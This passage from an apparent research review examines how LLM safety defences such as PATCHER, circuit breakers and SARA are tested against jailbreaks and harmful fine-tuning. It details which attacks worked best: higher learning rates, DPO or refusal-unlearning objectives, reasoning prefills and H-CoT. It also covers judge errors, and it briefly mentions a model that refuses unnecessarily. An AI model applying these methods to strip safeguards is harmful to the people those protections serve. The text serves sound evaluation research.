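where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. The first term asks for safe behaviour after the attack and the second for safe behaviour before it. In the main experiments, each simulated attack lasted 300 steps, the defender reused the result for 1,000 steps, and the cycle ran 15 times. Training took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety fine-tuning.

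The designers support the longer simulation with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient. For a small learning rate η, the bound is approximately

$$\eta\,\big(M_{-}T_{\text{test}}+M_{+}G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

$T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and the other symbols are constants describing how quickly the losses and gradients change. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second term. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, however long the simulation is, so an attacker who trains for long enough can still make the bound useless. The result also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one.

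The main test used a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) and a 2,000-step attack that updated all the weights. A fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were maths problems. Including the maths problems rewards the model for retaining some ability, so this attack already resembles the combined objective. The ASR on AdvBench was 56.0% after ordinary safety training and 18.2% with PATCHER. TAR did far worse, at 91.2%, but PATCHER's designers had trained that version themselves and shortened its training to match the other methods. On Llama-3-8B (2024), PATCHER lowered the AdvBench ASR from 90.7% to 56.4%, so the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

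The designers then varied the attack. The next table shows results on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI. When they tried several versions of a change, the table shows only the one that worked best against PATCHER.

| What changed | Attack | ASR, ordinary safety training | ASR, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Settings | Different learning-rate schedule | 39.8% | 28.0% |
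| Settings | Different data order | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| Settings | Different optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Settings | Higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Settings | LoRA with a higher learning rate | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| Objective | General instructions instead of maths | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Objective | Unlearning refusals first | 36.5% | 29.9% |
| Objective | Preference training (DPO) first | 46.8% | 44.6% |

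Raising the learning rate alone tripled the attack success rate against PATCHER. Changing the training objective did less damage in absolute terms but removed more of PATCHER's advantage over ordinary training. PATCHER's designers ran four attacks with a different loss, two using DPO and two that unlearned refusals. PATCHER did worse than ordinary training in two of the four, slightly in one and clearly in the other. The designers acknowledge that PATCHER is weak against certain learning rates and optimisers, and suggest simulating a wider range of attackers.

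PATCHER still outperformed the other methods when the attacker trained for longer on the same examples, but its protection weakened as the attacker used more distinct examples. Its protection also depended on the source of the harmful examples. When they came from the Toxic-DPO dataset, PATCHER's ASR on AdvBench was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training.

These tests can reasonably be called adaptive, and they go further than most. But each test changes one ordinary part of the attack, and none involves a search for a change to the weights that the simulated attacks missed. An attacker could also combine changes, such as a higher learning rate with DPO. The main results are averages over five seeds, and the table gives no spread for its variations, although the durability study had shown how much the luckiest run can matter.

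The size of the improvement also depends on the judge, which was Qwen3-Max for the main figures. When the designers rescored the main test with four other judges, the average ASR after ordinary training fell to between 13.5% and 21.6%, while PATCHER's was between 10.2% and 16.9%. PATCHER still performed best under each judge, but it reduced the ASR by only about a quarter, compared with nearly 60% under Qwen3-Max. A student's hand labels agreed moderately well with Qwen3-Max, but the designers don't break that comparison down by defence, so it doesn't show which judge measured the gap correctly.

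PATCHER also helped against prompt attacks. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 53.5% to 15.0%, though the attack ran for only 50 steps, a tenth of the original number. PAIR's success rate fell from 95.5% to 53.5%, about the same as with latent adversarial training.

### What a higher cost is worth

Even if none of these methods can stop a determined attacker, their designers could still claim that they make attacks require more resources. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings on household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it states the tools and the time, and people don't take it to mean that the safe is impossible to open.

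The claim that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning was similar, but it held only for some attack methods. An attacker could succeed without a longer run by changing the schedule or trying a few more times. Even if only one run in five had succeeded, an attacker would have needed five runs on average, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model five times is not a serious obstacle. To be believable, a claim about how much fine-tuning a defense withstands would have to give the budget needed by the best known attack, after a proper search over settings and objectives, and compare it with the budget needed for an undefended model.

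The training curves in *A Few Steps Further* track harmfulness as the attacker uses more data on both defended and undefended models, but they don't show the smallest fine-tuning budget an attack needs to succeed. Each curve comes from a single schedule planned for the full three passes, and an attacker with a smaller budget would plan a shorter one. Zloczower and colleagues also don't report total computing time.

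The comparison with safes also doesn't hold for open weights. A burglar has to open each safe separately, but one person who strips the protection from a model can publish the result for everyone else to download. The protection therefore has to be hard enough to remove that it deters the most capable attacker who is willing to share, and slowing down average attackers achieves little if it doesn't.

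On a company's fine-tuning service, each attacker has to repeat the attack, pay for it and risk suspension, so even a modest increase in cost could prevent some misuse. The company can also restrict the learning rate and the choice of loss, which prevents attackers from making several of the changes that worked best against PATCHER.

Qi, Wei and colleagues also see value in the more modest aim of preventing accidental damage by customers. An honest customer's data may still contain a few harmful examples, so the relevant results are those for low harmful shares. PATCHER's ASR rose more gradually than its rivals' as the harmful share went from zero to a fifth. A defense designed to resist attackers may not also prevent accidental damage. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo RepNoise, although earlier researchers had picked or written those examples for their effect on safety.

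## What papers report about the attacker and the score

Two teams ran the AutoDAN attack on the same unmodified model, Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023), and reported very different success rates. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues reported 58% on AdvBench and 52% on JailbreakBench. Lyu and colleagues reported 0.5%, which is one success in 200 HarmBench requests. For the TAP attack, the first paper reported 40% and 37%, and the second reported 5.5%. These differences are as large as the improvements claimed for many defences, but they must come from the requests, the attack settings and the scoring, because neither team had added a defence to the model.

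### Ten tests and who ran them

Tests by the people who proposed a defence are the least independent. They understand the method best, but a low attack success rate (ASR) helps them publish it. A rival team that uses the defence as a baseline has no reason to hide its failures, but gains little from training it well. A third party with no competing defence has neither problem, though it may be more interested in finding a striking failure than in confirming that the defence works.

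*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposed Staged-Competence, which trains a model on easy safety examples before hard ones. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) proposed SARA, which rewards a model for recognising a harmful request in its reasoning as well as for answering safely. The next table lists the tests of both methods alongside eight others.

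| Test | Defence | Attacker's knowledge and access | Budget | Attack | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Prefix-recovery training | Weights | Ten GCG runs, best three averaged | Prefills static, GCG re-optimised | Proposers |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Backtracking (reset) | Weights and method, no control of the reset token | Up to an hour on one H100 per request | One redesigned, the rest standard | Proposers |
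| Schwinn and Geisler (2024) | Circuit breakers | Weights, code and free choice of input vectors | 20 responses checked per request | Redesigned | Third party |
| Li, Han and colleagues (2024) | Circuit breakers and three others | Chat window | Up to 30 minutes per tester and request | Redesigned by hand | Third party |
| Sel and colleagues (2025) | Backtracking (BSAFE) | Can prefill | One prefill per request | Static | Proposers |
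| *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), prefill tests | Prefix-recovery training | Can prefill | One prefill per request at each length | Static | Rival |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | Circuit breakers | Method and output probabilities | 160 attempts per request | Redesigned | Third party |
| Lyu and colleagues (2026) | Prefix-recovery training | Can write part of the response | One random position per request | Static | Rival |
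| Kumar and colleagues (2026) | Staged-Competence | Can prefill and see token probabilities | 10 rewrites (PAIR) or 80 search steps (random search) | Prefills static, GCG transferred, three re-optimised | Proposers |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | SARA | Can prefill the reasoning | One prefill per request | Static prefills | Proposers |

All three third parties, who had no competing defence, redesigned their attacks. Only one of the five groups of proposers did so, and neither of the rivals did. The third parties all chose to test circuit breakers, so the method with the worst later results is also the one that outsiders have attacked hardest. None of them tested backtracking or Qi and colleagues' version of prefix-recovery training. These ten papers are not a random sample, but they suggest that the methods' later results partly reflect who chose to test them.

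The grades are rough. For example, Schwinn had worked on a related defence, and the designers of circuit breakers helped with his test. A rival's result can also be more convincing than its grade suggests if it goes against their interest. Zhou and colleagues compared their own method, SARA, with RECAP, the method of Peng and colleagues, and found that RECAP gave slightly safer final answers under prefilling.

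Most of these tests used open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, so they knew that no outside filter had blocked a response. On a commercial service, a low ASR could come from the model's training, a filter on its input or output, or both. To measure the effect of the training, a company would have to repeat the attack with the filters switched off and let the attacker optimise against the model alone.

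### Transferred suffixes in the curriculum paper

Kumar and colleagues train with DPO. To sort the pairs of safe and unsafe responses by difficulty, they have the untrained model answer each request and compare its answer with both responses:

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

Here $e$ is a vector representing a text's meaning, $\hat y$ is the model's own answer, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the safe and unsafe responses. A high value means the model already answers much like the safe response, so the pair is easy. Training goes through three stages from easy to hard, and each stage uses the model from the previous one as its reference.

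The team started from models whose safety training others had removed, and compared Staged-Competence with ordinary DPO on the same data. Staged-Competence made harmful tokens less likely well into a response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average drop in their log-probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The attack success rate, averaged over three models and five attacks, fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

For one of those attacks, GCG, the team optimised suffixes for 398 HarmBench requests on the ordinary release of each model, which still had its original safety training, then ran them unchanged on every version it had trained. This saved a lot of computing, because re-optimising for five training methods and three random seeds would have meant 15 GCG searches per request for each model family instead of one. But the test shows only whether suffixes found on the ordinary release still work, not how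 often GCG would succeed if it searched on the defended model.

The other three attacks, BEAST, PAIR and a random search over suffixes, did search on each defended model, using 40 requests. The paper states this difference, so readers can separate the two kinds of result. The last column below is calculated from the published five-attack averages by removing the prefill and GCG rates.

| Model (release year) | Training | No attack, range over three request sets | GCG, transferred | Three re-optimised attacks, average |
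|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | Ordinary DPO | 15.6–28.9% | 23.6% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | Staged-Competence | 7.8–20.6% | 10.4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Ordinary DPO | 33.3–45.9% | 31.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Staged-Competence | 9.7–18.4% | 13.4% | 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B (2024) | Ordinary DPO | 2.1–17.8% | 16.4% | 34% |
| Yi-1.5-9B (2024) | Staged-Competence | 0.3–6.6% | 2.7% | 9% |

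The GCG column may mostly measure how often each model complies with plain harmful requests, rather than the effect of the transferred suffixes. In five rows, the ASR with suffixes falls within the range for plain requests, and in the sixth it is below that range. The comparison isn't exact because the plain requests came from AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI instead of HarmBench. Running the 398 HarmBench requests without suffixes would show whether the suffixes made a difference.

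The re-optimised attacks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 40% on Qwen3-8B with Staged-Competence, three times the rate for transferred GCG. The method's advantage over ordinary DPO also shrank on that model, from a 58% reduction in ASR under transferred GCG to a reduction of about 20% under the re-optimised attacks. On Yi-1.5-9B, however, most of the advantage remained. The Yi result is better evidence for the method than any of the GCG results, although the three re-optimised attacks differ from GCG in other ways and were tested on far fewer requests.

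Kumar and colleagues call these three attacks model-adaptive, which is true in the sense that each searches on the model it attacks, but none was designed with the curriculum in mind. BEAST and the random search aim for a compliant opening, which may be a poor target on a model trained to suppress harmful text later in the response. The team also ran the random search only once per request, without restarts, and says its figures are a lower bound.

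### The same prefills in training and testing

An attacker who can prefill a model's written reasoning can start the model off planning how to comply. SARA uses reinforcement learning, with this reward for a harmful request:

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{cot}}\,R_{\text{SA}}+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ans}}$$

$R_{\text{cot}}$ scores the safety of the reasoning and $R_{\text{ans}}$ the safety of the answer, each from 0 to 1. $R_{\text{SA}}$ depends on how early in the reasoning a sentence both recognises the harm and turns away from helping. It is 0.75 if the first such sentence comes a quarter of the way through, and 0 if there is none.

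Half of the training examples began with prefilled reasoning. For harmful requests, this consisted of a fixed opening sentence and 100 tokens written by a weakly aligned model with 1.5 billion parameters. For harmless requests, it came from a model that tended to refuse unnecessarily. Zhou and colleagues made the harmful prefills for testing in the same way as those for training. The test requests were new, so the results show that the training carries over to other harmful requests. But the tests didn't cover attacker text with a different opening, length or author, and earlier tests of prefix-recovery training had shown that such changes can matter a great deal.

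*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of overlap as a form of data leakage. Its example is R2D2, a defence trained against GCG. R2D2 held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed for the same target openings, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed target.

Two further experiments in the SARA paper help separate familiarity with an attack from general robustness. In one, the team trained a version without prefilled reasoning. In the other, it tried H-CoT, which attacks the reasoning process and was not part of the training. Both models in the table date from 2025.

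| Model | Training | Unsafe answers, prefilled reasoning | Unsafe answers, H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None added | 12.1% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | SARA without prefills | 7.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | SARA | 2.6% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None added | 46.3% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SARA without prefills | 9.8% | – |
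| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SARA | 4.2% | 44% |

On the 14-billion-parameter model, most of the protection against prefills didn't depend on training on them, which counts in SARA's favour. On the smaller model, more than half of the gain depended on that training. Against H-CoT, nearly half of the answers were still unsafe after training. H-CoT may be the stronger attack, so the gap between the last two columns can't be attributed only to the model's familiarity with prefills. Still, a reader who saw only the prefill results would think the defence far more reliable than it is.

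The paper doesn't report testing SARA on prefills designed to defeat it. Since the reward favours early recognition of harm, an obvious test would be to prefill reasoning that acknowledges the danger and then explains it away.

### Which text the scorer reads

The same response can count as a success or a failure depending on the scoring rule. The next table shows how three common rules would probably score a response in which the model continues from a harmful opening prefilled by the attacker.

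| What the model does next | No refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens | Judge reads the prefill and the continuation | Judge reads only the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | Attack fails | Uncertain | Attack fails |
| Writes 200 harmful tokens, then refuses | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Refuses, then helps anyway | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
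| Writes gibberish | Attack succeeds | Uncertain | Attack fails |

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues searched for refusal phrases in a 50-token window. This rule takes little compute and works well if models either refuse quickly or comply, but it misclassifies gibberish and responses that refuse and then answer. A longer window would catch later refusals, but it would also count a response as a refusal when the model had already written something dangerous.

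Kumar and colleagues had a judge read the 20-token prefill together with the model's continuation. Even if the model refuses immediately after the prefill, the text still contains 20 harmful tokens, and a strict judge might mark the whole response as harmful. This could inflate the prefill ASR for every model in the paper. It would be especially unfair to recovery methods, which leave the harmful opening in place by design.

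Reasoning models add another choice in scoring, because the judge can read the reasoning, the answer or both. Under prefilling, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with RECAP gave an unsafe answer to 0.6% of requests. But the safety labels for the reasoning and the answer disagreed in 29.1% of responses, so in at least 28% the model reasoned unsafely and then answered safely. If the user can read the reasoning, the 0.6% figure leaves out a lot of text that an attacker might find useful.

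Zhu and colleagues found through hand labeling that some judges count a harmful-sounding answer as a success even when it is useless.

Small software details can affect the ASR as much as the scoring rule does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. With a system message, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the numerical precision and which tokens the suffix could contain. Without a system message, it was 47%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, mishandling an invisible space token before the target text lowered GCG's ASR by 28%. An evaluator who made that mistake when testing a defended model could easily credit the defence for the lower ASR.

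### Errors by model judges

Kumar and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, more carefully than most. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses that it had rated unsafe and 100 that it had rated safe, without seeing those ratings or which model had written each response. The judge's ratings matched the human labels 93% of the time. The other judges they tried matched them 91.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5), 84.5% (Llama Guard 2) and 82.0% (Claude Sonnet 5) of the time. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as their judge for backtracking.

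An agreement of 93% sounds high, but 13 of the 14 errors went the same way. Among the 100 responses that the judge had called safe, 13 were unsafe. If a judge reports a harmful rate of *r*, and its errors are as common as in this sample, the true rate is

$$0.99\,r+0.13\,(1-r)$$

A reported rate of 10% would then be about 22%. Such errors matter more when the reported rate is low, because the judge called most of the responses safe. This calculation is rough because the sample mixed responses from untrained and trained models. A trained model's refusals are probably easier to judge, which would make the correction smaller for a well-defended model.

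Kumar and colleagues argue that these errors make their improvement look smaller than it is, because ordinary DPO produces more harmful responses for the judge to miss. That would be true if the judge missed a fixed share of harmful responses. If instead 13% of the responses it labels safe are unsafe, whichever model wrote them, the true gap is about 14% smaller than the reported one. The published check doesn't break the errors down by training method, so it doesn't show which case holds. It also covers only responses to plain requests, not responses to attacks.

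A judge can also be biased towards or against a particular defence. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on more than five million responses. The two judges' ASRs differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models, even among models derived from the same Mistral 7B. They also cite a finding that judges wrongly mark responses from circuit-breaker models as harmful more often than those from other models. This error inflates the ASR measured against the defence, so high ASRs need checking as well as low ones.

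A defence that teaches a model to apologise could also benefit from judges' bias towards apologetic wording. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently better at ignoring it. Combining several judges into a jury reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The judges were choosing the safer of two sources, so the size of the effect may differ when they judge one response at a time.

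False positives add up when an attacker makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent. Even if every response is safe, the judge will record at least one false success on 18% of requests after 20 attempts each, and on 80% after 160. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower both figures. These errors make it important to check the judge's results. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of their responses by hand, and Nasr and colleagues say they checked every success.

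Using the same judge for training and testing is a further risk, because the model may learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. The judge that rewarded SARA for recognising harm also measured how often it did so. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with two judges not used in training. SARA's lead over RECAP under prefilling was 17.3 percentage points with the original judge and 15.3 and 18.2 with the other two, so the improvement wasn't specific to one judge. Zhou and colleagues' human check, like that of Kumar and colleagues, covered only responses to plain requests.

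Schwinn and colleagues point out a different problem with commercial models used as judges. The company may later change the model, and then nobody can repeat the original scoring.

### Small samples, training seeds and attack runs

If an attack succeeds on 2 of 40 requests, the measured ASR is 5%. The true rate on similar requests could be quite different. The exact 95% interval for *k* successes in *n* requests runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

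$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025$$

If an attack succeeds on 2 of 40 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 1% to 17%. The probability of two or more successes would be 2.5% if the true rate were at the lower limit, as would the probability of two or fewer if it were at the upper limit. With 20 successes in 400 requests, the measured rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%. Even 0 successes in 40 requests is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%.

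The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests the team chose. It does not account for errors by the judge or for the possibility that a stronger attack is available, and a larger sample would not solve either problem.

Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used only 40, 50 or 100 requests, usually without reporting a confidence interval. Large companies have the same problem when they rely on public data. Beyer and colleagues say that key results in OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, would be inconclusive if they rested on the public data sets alone.

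A small sample can still show a difference between methods when the effect is large. In the curriculum paper, the random search succeeded 38.3% of the time on Yi-1.5-9B after ordinary DPO and 5.8% after Staged-Competence. With 40 requests and three trained models per method, that is 46 successes in 120 attempts versus 7 in 120. The attempts aren't independent because each model received the same requests, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But under PAIR on Llama-3-8B, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

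That standard deviation needs interpreting too. The team trained each version three times with different random seeds and ran each attack once on each result. With one run per trained model, the variance of the scores is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{training}}+\sigma^2_{\text{attack}}$$

and nothing in the data separates the two terms. Kumar and colleagues say that their spread reflects the training, not randomness in the attack. That is right for a fixed prefill if the model's output is deterministic. But PAIR's rewrites and the target's replies both involve random sampling, so some of its spread must come from luck in the attack. Running each attack several times on each trained model would show how much. Qi and colleagues did the reverse with GCG, running it ten times on a single trained model, so their runs say nothing about whether a second training run would have been as robust.

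A developer usually releases one model, so the average over training seeds is a fair estimate of what a new training run would give. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep whatever works, so the more useful figure for attack runs is the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded, along with the number of runs. The durability study of RepNoise and TAR showed that a typical run can be misleading, since a few new seeds were enough to find attacks that worked.

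### A reporting checklist

- For each attack, give the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and say whether the attack was static, transferred, re-optimised or redesigned. On Qwen3-8B, transferred GCG succeeded 13% of the time and the re-optimised attacks averaged 40%.
- Run the same requests without the attack. Transferred GCG suffixes may have added nothing to plain harmful requests.
- Run the attack on the unmodified model with the same software and settings. AutoDAN's ASR on one such model was 0.5% in one paper and more than 50% in another.
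- Test with harmful text from a source that played no part in training. SARA gave unsafe answers to about 3% of requests with familiar prefills and 48% under H-CoT on the same model.
- Say which text the scorer read and where it stopped. RECAP's answers were unsafe 0.6% of the time, but its reasoning was unsafe in at least 28% of responses.
- Check the judge by hand on attacked outputs from the defended model, including responses it called safe. GPT-4o-mini missed 13 harmful responses in 100 that it had called safe.
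- Give the number of successes and requests with an interval. A reported 5% from 40 requests could be 17%.
- Report training seeds and attack runs separately, because one attack on each of three trained models can't show how lucky the attacker was.
- Say who trained the tested model and whether they have a competing defence. Lyu and colleagues trained their own prefix-recovery baseline on openings of exactly 50 tokens, half the longest that Qi and colleagues had used.
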